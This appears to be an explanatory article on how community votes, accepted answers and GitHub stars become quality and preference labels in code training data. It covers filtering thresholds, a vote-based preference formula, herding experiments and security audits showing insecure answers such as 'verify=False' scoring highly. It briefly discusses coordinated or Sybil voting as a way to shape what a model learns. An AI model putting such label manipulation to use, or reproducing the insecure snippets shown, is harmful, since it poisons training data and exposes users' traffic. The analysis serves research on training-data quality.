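# Community votes as quality labels for code training data, and how they are manipulated

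## How votes, accepted answers and stars become training labels

Large language models learn to write code from published code and technical text. Two important sources are Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, and GitHub, where developers store and share software projects, called repositories. Both hold far more than any team could read, and the quality varies a great deal. The people who build training sets therefore look for signs of quality that are easy to collect. The platforms already display several, including votes on posts, the mark an asker puts on the answer that solved the problem, users' reputation points, and stars on repositories. Users leave these crowd signals for their own reasons, and dataset builders later treat them as quality labels.

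Using votes as quality labels can go wrong in two ways. Honest votes may still be a poor guide to whether code is correct or secure. Someone with an interest in what a model learns may also use a few accounts to cast dishonest votes. How much either problem matters depends on who can vote, what a vote is worth, and what a training pipeline does with the resulting score.

### Who votes, who accepts, who stars

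Users of Stack Overflow can vote a question or an answer up or down, and the post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. For most of the site's history, users needed a minimum reputation to vote. The old thresholds were 15 points for an upvote and 125 for a downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025). In autumn 2025 the company opened voting to users below those limits, through what it calls free votes. It explained in *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) that the reputation requirements had once been practical against spam and bad actors, but now kept newcomers from contributing. If free votes count toward a score in the same way as ordinary ones, then votes from late 2025 onward come from a wider and less established group than the votes in older copies of the site, and an account can affect scores without first earning reputation.

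An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points. An upvote on a question originally earned the same, but its value has changed twice, which is why older papers disagree with newer ones. The company cut it to 5 in March 2010, explaining in Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) that it wanted to encourage good answers above all. In November 2019 it restored the value to 10, as announced in Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019), and recalculated everyone's past points to match. It expected about 2.4 million people to gain, so a user's reputation could rise that month without any new activity. Reputation partly reflects what the company wanted to reward at the time, and so does any measure of expertise based on it.

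Unlike voting, accepting an answer is up to one person, the asker. According to a community FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the platform runs, the asker can accept only one answer at a time but can move or withdraw the mark whenever they like. Acceptance earns the answer's author 15 points and the asker 2. Askers may accept their own answers after 48 hours, but earn no points for doing so. The accepted answer appears at the top of the page on most Stack Exchange sites, but not on Stack Overflow, which is also part of the network.

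The meaning of the accepted mark is less settled than the rules for giving it. The FAQ advises askers to accept the answer they personally found most helpful, but commenters object that the mark should go to the answer most helpful in general. In Meta Stack Exchange's *Accepted answers*, a user looking for an official position found two. The label that appeared over the mark called it the best answer, while Stack Overflow's own About page said "it just means that it worked for the person who asked". The second reading seems safer for anyone building a dataset, because the asker is the person who did not know how to solve the problem.

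After years of focusing on questions with a single right answer, Stack Overflow opened a trial of open-ended, opinion-based questions to all users on 19 February 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Votes on these threads may reflect shared taste as much as whether the code works, so pipelines that use newer copies of the site will need to separate them from ordinary troubleshooting threads.

A GitHub star is an even looser measure of quality. According to GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars*, starring a repository lets a user find it again and shows appreciation to the maintainer. Users can star a project with a click on its main page, without running or reading the code. Many of GitHub's rankings depend on star counts, and GitHub also uses them to choose popular repositories for its Explore page, so stars make a repository more visible, which presumably attracts more stars. Anyone can see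 who starred a public repository, which helps researchers look for fake stars.

### Code that works and code that is safe

Suppose a programmer's Python script has to fetch data from a company server, and the connection fails with a certificate error. A certificate is the file with which a server proves its identity, and the error means that the script could not confirm whose server it had reached. One answer on the forum switches the check off:

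```python
requests.get("https://data.example.com", verify=False)
```

The connection now works. The answer is correct in the ordinary sense that the code does what the asker wanted. It is also insecure: the script will accept a certificate from anybody, so an attacker positioned between the script and the server can pose as the server and read or alter the traffic. Another answer leaves the check on and names the certificate authority that the company uses:

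```python
requests.get("https://data.example.com", verify="company-ca.pem")
```

This answer takes longer because the asker has to find that file first, but both answers make the error message go away. Someone who tries them one after the other will see no difference on the screen. That person's vote can fairly reflect correctness without giving any information about security.

Code can also be safe without working. An answer can handle certificates properly and still fail because it calls a function that the library has since removed. So evidence that votes track working code would not show that they track safe code, and vice versa.

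### Thresholds

The simplest use of a crowd signal is as a filter, a rule that keeps or drops documents. In *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*, Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, of about 60 million parameters, to propose the changes a human reviewer would ask for in Java code. They first trained it on Java and technical English in general by having it fill in hidden words. For this stage they used Stack Overflow answers that had a Java tag, at least one code snippet, and at least five upvotes, an accepted mark, or both. They wanted to exclude low-quality answers, including wrong code. The rule left 1,018,163 answers. After cleaning, 977,379 remained, about two thirds of the texts in that training stage.

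The rule requires either acceptance or a minimum number of upvotes, so the asker's account alone can qualify an answer that nobody has upvoted by accepting it. If the researchers counted upvotes, as they wrote, and not the net score, an answer with six upvotes and nine downvotes also qualifies.

The rule does not take security into account. If the `verify=False` answer has 14 upvotes and the careful one has 5, both enter the training set, and the model learns from each in the same way. If the careful answer had only 4 upvotes and no accepted mark, only the insecure one would remain. A filter that ignores security can therefore still raise the share of insecure code by removing secure answers that were posted late or that fewer people voted for.

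For the later, specialised training, the same team selected Java projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, ten contributors and 50 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can review). Here the star and contributor thresholds were meant only to exclude personal and toy projects. Ten stars seem reasonable evidence that a project is more than a personal exercise, but much weaker evidence about the quality of its code.

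Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a stricter threshold in *YuLan*, which describes an open language model with 12 billion parameters from Renmin University of China. They filtered GitHub repositories by popularity, requiring more than 100 stars as of 12 March 2023. They then applied many rules to the files, covering length, the proportion of letters and digits, and duplicates. Those rules remove configuration files and data dumps, but a neatly formatted file that skips certificate checks would pass all of them.

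Researchers still use star thresholds. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark (a set of test tasks) in which AI agents have to make real software run faster. The researchers started from 103,475 repositories with recent activity by coding agents and kept only those with 10 to 4,999 stars. The lower limit alone removed 93,992 of them, or 91%. The upper limit, which excluded the most-starred repositories, fits the researchers' wish to get beyond mature, heavily maintained projects. Because the repositories became test tasks and not training data, the case is evidence only of a habit among researchers. Stars were also only a rough filter, since a language model then assessed the source code of the remaining candidates and people worked with an agent to check the 239 most promising, of which 100 made it into the benchmark.

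### Sorting and choosing

A pipeline can also use votes to rank answers or choose which ones to keep. Zhu and colleagues did both with Stack Exchange. They dropped answers with a score below 4, sorted the rest from highest to lowest, and kept at most five per question. For the sorting, they gave accepted answers a score of infinity, so these always came first. Since they filtered before sorting, an accepted answer with a score of 3 would apparently have been dropped.

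The order of answers matters because a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. If a question and its answers form one document, the top answer comes right after the question. Sorting by votes therefore teaches the model to follow a question with the answer that the asker accepted or voters liked best.

Zhu and colleagues settled on a cutoff of 4 after looking at how scores were distributed and reading random samples of answers at each level. They give no figures for how well scores matched quality, though. They also describe the score as running from 0 to 10, but Stack Exchange scores have no such ceiling (the FAQ answer on acceptance stands above 1,000). They may have rescaled the scores first, in which case their 4 isn't the same as a score of 4 on the website, and readers can't tell how strict the filter was.

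For Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform, the team also considered each answer's author. They added up each user's upvotes, thanks, bookmarks and followers, classed users above a threshold as high-quality, and kept those users' well-upvoted answers. Using reputation as a training label is attractive because a single answer may have only a handful of votes while its author has thousands. But it also means that an author's popularity on one subject counts in favour of their code on another.

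In *Name of the Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the training data for StarCoder 2, an open family of code models with up to 15 billion parameters. They kept Stack Overflow questions with at least three answers and set no minimum score. They found that many answers did not match their questions because of format errors in the site's data files, so they had a language model, Llama 2, rate 20,000 question-answer pairs. They used the 10,000 best pairs as good examples and created bad examples by attaching the remaining 10,000 answers to other questions at random. They trained a small classifier on these examples and dropped every question whose answers had an average classifier score below a cutoff. About 11.4 million questions remained.

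That procedure does not use votes, so a group of accounts could not move an answer up or down by voting. But the classifier's bad examples were answers to other questions, so it learned to recognise whether an answer belongs with its question. The `verify=False` answer does belong with its question, so replacing votes with a model left the security problem about the same.

StarCoder 2's pipeline had no star threshold, but stars still influenced which files it kept. When several source files were near-copies, the team kept one, preferring files from repositories with more stars and forks (a fork is a user's own copy of a repository). The cutoff for near-copies was a similarity of 0.7, where 1 means identical. A security fix often changes only a line or two, so the repaired and unrepaired versions of a long file would usually count as near-copies, and the star count could decide which one ends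 up in the training data. This is an inference from the rule; Lozhkov and colleagues did not measure it. The team behind SantaCoder, an earlier model from the same project, also tested stars as an outright filter.

### Votes as preference labels

Preference training uses votes more explicitly than filtering and sorting, which leave the model to infer what, if anything, the votes meant. A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a preference model, which gives any answer a numerical rating. They can then train a chatbot to produce answers that get high ratings. Hand-made comparisons are expensive, but developers can get millions of comparisons from forum votes for free.

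At the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried such public data as a preliminary stage, before training on smaller sets of more specific human preferences. They turned the votes on each Stack Exchange answer into a number, which it is best to call a grade, to keep it apart from the score on the website:

```text
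grade = round(log2(1 + u)) + a      if u is 0 or more
grade = -1                          if u is negative
```

Here *a* is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other. Askell and colleagues call *u* the number of upvotes, but they also provide for negative values, and a plain count of upvotes can't be negative. So *u* is presumably the score, upvotes minus downvotes. Worked out, the formula gives these grades:

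| Score on the website | Grade | Grade if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 | 5 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 | 6 |
| 45 to 89 | 6 | 7 |

(The formula is not explicit about accepted answers with a negative score; the table takes the −1 to apply to them as well.)

In the certificate error example, with invented votes, the answer that switches the check off has 14 upvotes and no downvotes. The base-2 logarithm of 15 is 3.91, which rounds to 4. The answer that keeps the check on has 5 upvotes, and the logarithm of 6 is 2.58, which rounds to 3. If the two become a pair, the insecure answer is labeled "better".

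Suppose the asker later reads both answers more carefully and accepts the secure one. Its grade rises to 4, the same as the insecure answer's. Askell and colleagues drew pairs only from answers with different grades, so these two can no longer form one. The asker's choice removes a pair that favoured the insecure answer but doesn't create one that favours the secure answer. To be preferred, the secure answer would need a score of at least 11 with the accepted mark, or at least 22 without it. If the asker had instead accepted the insecure answer, which did fix the problem, the grades would be 5 for the insecure answer and 3 for the secure one.

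Taking the logarithm has the sensible effect of making the difference between 400 and 410 votes negligible. It also determines how much the asker's acceptance counts relative to other users' votes. Before rounding, acceptance adds as much to the label as doubling 1 + *u*, which is equivalent to 8 more votes for an answer with a score of 7 and 64 more for one with a score of 63. Acceptance therefore counts for more votes the more popular the answer already is, which is hard to defend as a measure of what the asker knows.

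At the bottom of the table, a single vote can change an answer's grade. One upvote raises it from 0 to 1, and one downvote lowers it from 0 to −1, while an answer with 45 votes can gain another 44 and keep the same grade. One person's vote can therefore decide which of two barely noticed answers is labeled better. The labeled pair records only which answer had the higher grade, so a 6 against a 1 looks the same as a 1 against a 0.

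Two further steps in the method sharpen the effect. Askell and colleagues converted their ranked data into a binary form, in which an answer is good or bad. In the example that makes the secure answer bad, although five people upvoted it and nobody objected. Their training also had two goals at once, which they wrote as a sum:

```text
L_total = λ · L_PM + μ · L_LM,good
```

The first term penalises the model for rating the worse answer above the better one. The second penalises it for failing to predict the text of the better answer, word by word. With both weights set to 1, the model learned to rank well and to imitate the better answers, and this combination transferred to later tasks better than either term alone. The researchers suspected that a model trained only on ranking relies on trivial features such as length. When a label wrongly favours an insecure answer, the combined training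 teaches the model both to rate that answer higher and to write it.

The dataset was large for its time. Its 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, which covered all subjects and not just programming, made up about 70% of the data, and the rest came from Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits. For Reddit, the team skipped the formula and labelled the comment with more upvotes as better. After this preliminary stage, models of up to 52 billion parameters needed fewer human comparisons to do well on choosing between summaries, completing everyday scenarios and judging ethical cases. These results are good evidence that votes contain something worth learning, but they provide no evidence about secure code because none of the tests involved any.

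### What the leading laboratories use

The cases above don't show which of today's commercial models learned from votes, or by which rule. Most come from universities and open projects, which routinely publish their methods. Anthropic's 2021 paper shows that a leading laboratory knew how to use votes and found them helpful in research, but it doesn't show that any product of 2025 or 2026 uses the same formula, or uses votes at all. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in their early 2024 survey of the field that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini came without details of their development. Several other developers, including those of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek Coder, had released their models for download but not their training data.

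Companies still pursue this idea. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team published WorldPM, a preference model trained on forum votes at a larger scale than Anthropic had used. It is unclear how much of this work reaches the models people use, and how much votes still matter once developers add their own human comparisons, automatic tests and text from other models.

Votes may also influence the code that AI tools suggest without being used in training. In its November 2025 roadmap, Stack Overflow described a server, then in beta, that lets AI tools retrieve its questions, answers and comments directly. It also described its own AI assistant, which leads users to "community-validated answers". If such a tool prefers answers with high scores, the 14 votes on `verify=False` can influence its suggestions, regardless of how its developers filtered the training data.

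## What a vote measures: theory and experiments on voters

Using votes as a quality label assumes that many readers together judge code better than one reader would. The classic argument for this assumption is the jury theorem, in which the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how often a group reaches the right decision by majority. The theorem supports the assumption under some conditions and counts against it under others.

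### The jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one right and one wrong. He assumed that each voter picks the right option with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. He also assumed that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

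For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance is:

```text
P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n+1)/2 to n, of  C(n,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k)
```

*C(n,k)* is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* voters get it right, and the rest of the term is the probability that exactly those voters do. With 25 voters, at least 13 have to be right, so the sum runs from 13 to 25. The formula gives these results:

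| Voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The two columns are symmetric. If each voter is slightly more likely to choose the wrong option than the right one, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely, so a score of 100 deserves less trust than a score of 5.

Voting on Stack Overflow only roughly fits this picture, because users can upvote both answers or neither, and they decide whether to vote at all. Still, a preference pair built from votes treats the scores of two answers as a jury's verdict, so it matters whether Condorcet's two assumptions hold.

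### What a voter can check

Anyone with the certificate error can test an answer by running it. The test is imperfect because the voter may have a different version of the library, but it takes a minute and gives a clear result. A *p* of 0.6 or more seems reasonable for the question "does this code run?", so 25 votes should be much better evidence than one.

The same test gives no information about whether the code is secure, but that alone would not push *p* below one half. Voters who couldn't tell would be right half the time, and so would their majority. For *p* to fall to 0.4, something has to draw voters toward the wrong answer. Here, the line with `verify=False` is the quicker fix, and people who reward speed will vote for it without having thought about security.

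Some voters know about certificates and will vote the other way, so *p* probably varies a lot by topic. The 0.4 is only an illustration, although one audit of Stack Overflow found that insecure answers had a higher mean score than secure ones.

Voters may not be answering either of these questions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict people's choices in seven fields, including votes and accepted answers on Stack Overflow. They compared programs that check a text, written criteria that a language model applies, and a model trained directly on the texts and the choices. In software engineering, the trained model captured something that the programs and criteria missed, with a gap of 8% to 28% depending on the task. Across all the fields, the reasons behind community votes were harder to put into words than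 those behind the picks of editors and judges, and the researchers found the gaps where work was novel, surprising or clearly written. Voters may therefore be responding partly to how an answer reads.

### When voters follow one another

Independence is the easier assumption to break, because Stack Overflow displays the current score next to every post. Suppose that 25 people vote, each with a *p* of 0.6, but eight of them just copy the first voter. The first voter's opinion now counts nine times. If it is right, the majority is almost sure to be right, since only 4 of the other 16 voters need to agree. If it is wrong, 13 of those 16 have to outvote it, which happens about 7% of the time. Overall the majority is right in about 63% of cases, down from 85%, and barely better than one person deciding alone. (If someone casts the nine votes dishonestly, through Sybil accounts that only look like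 separate users, the 7% is all that remains.)

Copying doesn't always do harm. When *p* is 0.4, the same eight copiers raise the majority's chance of being right from 15% to 37%, because they bring it closer to a single voter's 40%. Independent votes are an advantage only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

How much do people really copy? A high score doesn't answer that, since a good post would collect many votes anyway. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (published in *Science* in 2013), got around the problem with a randomised experiment. They worked with a news site, similar to Reddit, where users rate each other's comments. The researchers tracked 101,281 comments over five months, as UPI (2013) reported. A newspaper article reposted by Observatório da Imprensa gives the size of the treatment: 4,049 comments received an arbitrary upvote right after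 they appeared and 1,942 received a downvote. That would leave about 95,000 as a comparison group. (MIT News describes all 101,281 as manipulated, but this seems to be the size of the whole sample.)

The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally have upvoted the comment, 6.6 would after a planted upvote. The effect accumulated, and by the end, comments with a planted upvote had ratings 25% higher on average than untreated ones. According to MIT News, they were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

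Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Users made no similar effort to correct planted upvotes. If voters on code behave the same way, an attacker would find it easier to raise a bad answer's score than to lower a good one's.

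A planted vote might also change who votes without changing anyone's opinion. The team could examine this because it observed the same users many times. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, wrote that the planted votes drew attention and more voting, but that there was little sign they attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users, which suggests that opinions changed.

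None of this evidence comes from programmers, and it may not apply to them. Herding on upvotes appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, general news, "fun" or IT. However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in IT, because its 4,049 upvoted comments were spread over seven topics, an average of about 580 each. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher quoted by MIT News, also wondered whether the preference for positive votes was peculiar to that site.

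*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match, an experiment on Stack Overflow itself. For 121 days in 2022, a script selected new questions at random and gave some of them one or two upvotes. The final sample was 22,856 questions, each from a different user. After four weeks, 56% of the untreated questions had an answer, and the planted upvotes raised that share by about 9 percentage points. Treated questions also had about 12 more views, compared with an average of 75, and about 0.2 more votes, compared with an average close to zero. A second planted upvote changed the vote figure by only 0.009, so presumably the count excludes the planted votes and the extra 0.2 came from other users.

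An early upvote therefore seems to bring more votes among programmers. The reason is less clear than on the news site, because an upvote also moves a question up in Stack Overflow's rankings. The higher score may have influenced later voters, or more people may simply have seen the question. About a third of the planned sample also dropped out, mostly because questions had been deleted by the time of the follow-up. The experiment tested votes on questions, while training pipelines mostly use the scores of answers.

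The planted upvotes also made their recipients more likely to answer other people's questions. Within four weeks, 18.4% had done so, compared with 16.3% of the other users. Wachs and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Jiang (2025), in which random upvotes on answers led already active users to answer 15% more. Votes thus affect who keeps writing as well as how existing posts rank, and an upvote on an insecure shortcut gives its author some encouragement to post another.

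### Early answers and visible answers

Suppose two equally good answers are posted an hour apart. Only the first is visible during that hour, and it may collect two or three votes. The site then lists it above the second. Readers start at the top, and many will stop there if the first answer fixes their problem, so fewer of them see the second. A year later the scores may be 40 and 6, even though nobody compared the two and preferred the first.

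Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, built a statistical model to separate these influences. They reconstructed the sequence of votes on each answer and estimated the chance that the next vote would be positive:

```text
P(next vote is up) = sigmoid( q + λ·R + ν·L + β/(1 + D) )
```

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. *R* is the proportion of votes so far that were positive, *L* is the answer's relative length, and *D* is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. The weights λ and β measure how strongly a community reacts to earlier votes and to position. The researchers take *q*, the part these factors leave unexplained, as the answer's quality. By assumption, position matters most near the top. The first answer gets a boost of β/2, the second β/3 and the tenth β/11, so dropping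 from first to second reduces the boost about 18 times as much as dropping from ninth to tenth.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 120 Stack Exchange communities, including programmers' forums. Voters in computing communities such as Ask Ubuntu were particularly responsive to answers that were already popular. Voters in mathematical communities showed strong conformity but paid less attention to trends. Ranking answers by *q* agreed better than the site's own ranking with a language model's assessment of quality and with the sentiment of users' comments.

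This adjustment doesn't show a dataset builder whether code is secure, though it may well make votes fairer. An answer's *q* reflects how readers would have voted if it had been at the top with an even split of earlier votes. If most readers would still have preferred an answer with `verify=False`, that answer keeps the higher *q*. In Condorcet's terms, the method is meant to restore independence but doesn't change *p*. It also relies on a strong assumption, which the researchers acknowledge, that nothing about an answer's appearance except its length influences both its position and its votes.

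Data on programmers clearly show the advantage of being early. In *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow*, Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues (2026) examined 59,398 answers to 3,323 questions about Android, Google's operating system for phones. They divided each answer's score by the total for its thread and tested which features correlated with a high share. Speed had the strongest correlation. The longer an answer came after its question, the smaller its share tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.50 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The author's reputation was second at 0.41. The correlation was 0.26 for the number of code blocks, 0.19 for the number of words, and close to zero for readability.

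Part of the −0.50 may come from how shares are calculated. An answer's share tends to be smaller in a thread with 40 answers than in one with 4, and threads with 40 answers have usually been collecting them for years. Late answers are therefore more common in threads where all shares are small. Skilled people may also answer faster. The team selected questions with at least 50 upvotes, so the results provide little evidence about quiet threads in which one or two votes decide the label.

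The reputation figure is just as hard to interpret, because good authors earn reputation by writing good answers, voters may trust a name they recognise, and reputation consists largely of past votes. Help Net Security's *Secure coding in Java*, a news report on a study of Java forum posts, describes correct security fixes that remained less popular and less visible because their authors had little reputation. If that explanation is right, voters sometimes respond to the author's reputation rather than the quality of the code.

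For security, an early answer's head start may matter more than these correlations suggest. Someone can post `verify=False` within a minute of reading the question. A careful answer takes longer to write, and the shortcut may already be at the top by the time someone posts one.

*The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) analysed which answers people chose as best in 250 Stack Exchange communities. Its 2016 preprint reports that as the number of answers grew, both voters and askers relied more on an answer's place on the page and its share of the thread's words. Askers relied on these shortcuts more than voters did. The researchers suggested that voters might be more proficient because they needed a higher reputation to take part. The difference between askers and voters may have narrowed since Stack Overflow opened voting to newcomers in late 2025.

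The accepted mark isn't independent of the votes either. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2015 finding by Gantayat and colleagues that once an asker had accepted an answer, the community voted for it over alternatives whose scores had been similar or higher. The formula that Askell and colleagues used at Anthropic adds a point for acceptance to a grade based on votes, so it counts the asker's opinion twice if acceptance has already attracted some of those votes.

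### What developers respond to when they read

Two experiments in which people judged programming answers directly found no clear effect of score or position. This is a little surprising, because the evidence so far suggests that both matter a great deal.

*The Impact of Surface Features on Choice of (in)Secure Answers* (Van Der Linden, Williams and colleagues, 2022; first published online in 2020) studied people who read a Stack Overflow thread without taking part in it. The study combined a controlled experiment with an analysis of the reasons people gave, and had 1,188 participants. It examined the detail of the explanation, the answer's score, the accepted mark and the security of the code. The amount of explanation affected which answer people selected, but the score and the accepted mark had no statistically significant effect.

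The participants' reasons help explain this. They gained confidence from how an answer looked, whether or not it worked, was secure or had the community's support. Van Der Linden and colleagues concluded that votes do little to steer readers away from insecure code. Even if knowledgeable users downvote an insecure answer, a later reader may still choose it because its explanation is thorough.

In an experiment by Figl and colleagues, 91 students and professionals read three imitation Stack Overflow threads, each with three Python answers, and rated every answer for helpfulness from 1 to 7. Most participants had at least two years of programming experience. The code in some answers had blocks of comments, some had short comments at the ends of lines, and some had none. The team also varied the order of the answers, and showed one group scores of 10, 3 and 0 from top to bottom while the other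 group saw no scores.

Blocks of comments raised the rating by about 1.5 points over code without comments, and short comments by about 0.6. The estimated effects of position and of showing scores were close to zero. Figl and colleagues say the finding on scores contradicts the earlier experiment, which they cite as evidence that scores sway readers. But Van Der Linden and colleagues report in their abstract that scores did not sway readers, so the two studies agree on this point.

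The apparent conflict with the voting data may arise because Figl and colleagues asked people to read all three answers, which removes most of the advantage of being at the top. On the real site, a score can affect which answers people read, even if it doesn't persuade anyone who reads them all. Figl and colleagues suspect that three answers were too few for people to need shortcuts, which fits the finding that people rely on shortcuts more in longer threads. Their answers also all worked and gave the same or very similar results, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would lead people to accept broken or insecure code.

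After the experiment, the 85 participants who knew Stack Overflow rated how important its features were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the accepted mark 67 and the author's reputation only 21. Yet reputation had the second-strongest correlation with score in the Android data. Either reputable authors mostly write better answers, or reputation affects voters more than they realise. A survey can't establish which.

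For training data, the effect of explanations may be the most important result here. Readers who vote the way these participants judged will favor answers that are long, commented and confidently explained. A preference model trained on such votes can learn to score these answers higher, and Askell and colleagues already suspected that their models relied on features such as length. Comments and explanations are useful, but they can also accompany insecure code, such as a request that turns off certificate checking with `verify=False`.

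### What developers mean by a star

Most of what researchers know about the meaning of stars comes from asking GitHub users. For *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente emailed 4,370 developers in March 2017 who had each recently starred one of the 5,000 most-starred repositories, and 791 replied. When asked why they had given the star, 52.5% said that they liked the project, 51.1% that they wanted to find it again, and 36.7% that they used it or had used it. (People could give several reasons.) So nearly two thirds didn't mention using the software. One developer had starred a project to try it later, so that star isn't evidence that the software works.

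The same developers treated other people's stars as more meaningful. Of the 777 who answered the question, 73% said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, and about a quarter of those said it strongly influenced their decision. The figure for all developers may be lower, since everyone surveyed had recently starred a popular repository and fewer than one in five of those contacted replied.

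If these answers are typical, stars attract more stars, much as early votes attract more votes. Developers use a project partly because it has many stars, and using it is one of the reasons they give for adding another. Unlike votes on answers, stars can't be negative. A developer who tries a library, finds that it skips certificate checks and goes elsewhere leaves the count unchanged, so developers who reject a library can't outvote those who starred it, however many there are. Borges and Valente warn that choosing projects by their stars may favour those with active marketing over those with sound engineering, and they recommend that maintainers who want more stars promote their work on social media.

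## Audits of answers: security and correctness against votes

Voters who reward quick fixes and thorough explanations could still favour good code. Several teams have checked this on Stack Overflow by comparing the code in a large batch of answers with a list of known mistakes, then looking at how voters and askers had treated the answers that contained them.

### What askers accepted

For *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2017), Meng, Nagy and colleagues collected 22,195 Stack Overflow threads containing the words "java" and "security", and dropped those without code, without an accepted answer, or with a downvoted question. They read the rest and kept 497 relevant threads from 2008 to 2016. They then judged by hand whether each accepted answer was safe, taking the comments and the other answers into account.

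The study found insecure accepted answers in three topics. Eleven threads dealt with SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic. In nine of these, the asker had accepted code that skips certificate checks, the Java equivalent of `verify=False`. Twelve threads involved protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send an unintended request. Spring Security, a Java framework, turns this protection on by default. The protection made five of the twelve askers' programs fail, and all five askers accepted advice to turn it off. Six threads covered storing passwords as hashes, scrambled values meant to be hard to reverse. Three of those askers accepted an insecure method.

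Insecure answers were accepted in 17 of the 29 threads, but those are only about 3% of all 497 threads. Most of the other threads dealt with matters such as configuring a framework or reading a key from a file. Askers seem to accept insecure answers mainly when a protection causes the error message, so that removing it counts as a fix.

The askers' comments suggest that they accepted these answers in good faith. One wrote, after switching off the forgery protection, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default". The accepted mark accurately reflected that the program now worked. Another asker kept defending MD5, an old and broken hash function, after several people had advised against it, and ranked four hash functions by strength in exactly the wrong order. Askers can be persuaded, though, as when one who had asked how to bypass the certificate checks accepted an answer that kept them on.

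### How Chen and colleagues labelled 1,429 answers

Twenty-nine threads are too few to test whether votes track security. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) built a much larger sample, also of Java code. They searched answers in threads with any of 93 tags and used a program to pick out code that seemed to call a security library. This gave 25,855 snippets from 23,224 posts.

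The collection was too large to read in full, so the team kept only snippets with at least one near-copy elsewhere in it. They reasoned that code people post repeatedly is likely to be typical and to reach many readers. The team read all 8,690 remaining snippets. Nearly two thirds had nothing to do with security, and the other 3,121 came from 1,429 answers. The team counted an answer as insecure if any of its labelled snippets broke a rule on their list, and as secure otherwise. By this standard, 785 answers were secure and 644 were insecure.

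The rules covered five topics, and the results differed enormously between them:

| Topic | Examples of what counted as insecure | Share of answers that were insecure |
|---|---|---|
| SSL/TLS | Accepting any certificate or any server name; using TLS 1.0 | 70% |
| Random numbers | A predictable generator; a fixed starting value | 48% |
| Symmetric encryption (one shared key) | Outdated ciphers such as DES; a key written into the code | 46% |
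| Hash functions | MD5 or SHA-1 for passwords or signatures | 29% |
| Asymmetric encryption (a public and a private key) | RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits | 6% |

SSL/TLS was also the largest topic, with 355 insecure answers out of 505 (70%). This fits what Meng and colleagues found about certificate errors, but the 70% includes code that specified "TLS" without a version, which counted as insecure because Java could then fall back on version 1.0, as well as code that switched off certificate checks. One prolific user posted nine insecure snippets, of which seven used an insecure version of TLS and two trusted every certificate. Both kinds are worth keeping out of training data, but trusting every certificate is far more dangerous.

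The labels also apply later knowledge to old answers. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, four used TLS 1.0, which researchers didn't find to be broken until 2011 or 2012, according to Chen and colleagues. People who upvoted those answers in 2009 couldn't have known. This makes the audit a rather harsh test of the voters, though the timing makes no difference to a model learning from the code. The audit also errs in the other direction, because it counted code that broke none of the listed rules as secure even if it had some other weakness.

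### Fourteen against five

The insecure answers had an average score of 14, and the secure ones 5. This became the audit's best-known result. Chen and colleagues put it in their abstract, and Help Net Security's *Popular coding advice doesn't necessarily equal secure coding advice* repeated it to support its headline. Readers would naturally take this to mean that programmers prefer insecure answers by almost three to one.

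The team's own statistical test doesn't support that reading. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the answers by score and checks whether one group tends to rank above the other. The test gave p = 0.97 for scores, which means that if secure and insecure answers had the same distribution of scores, chance alone would produce a difference in ranks at least this large 97% of the time. A randomly picked insecure answer is therefore about as likely to score below a randomly picked secure one as above it.

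The two results are compatible because a few very popular answers can raise an average without affecting the ranks much. The 644 insecure answers have about 5,800 more points in total than they would if they averaged 5, as the secure answers do. Twenty answers with scores of around 295 would account for the whole excess, and the other 624 could then also average 5. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but it must be something like this.

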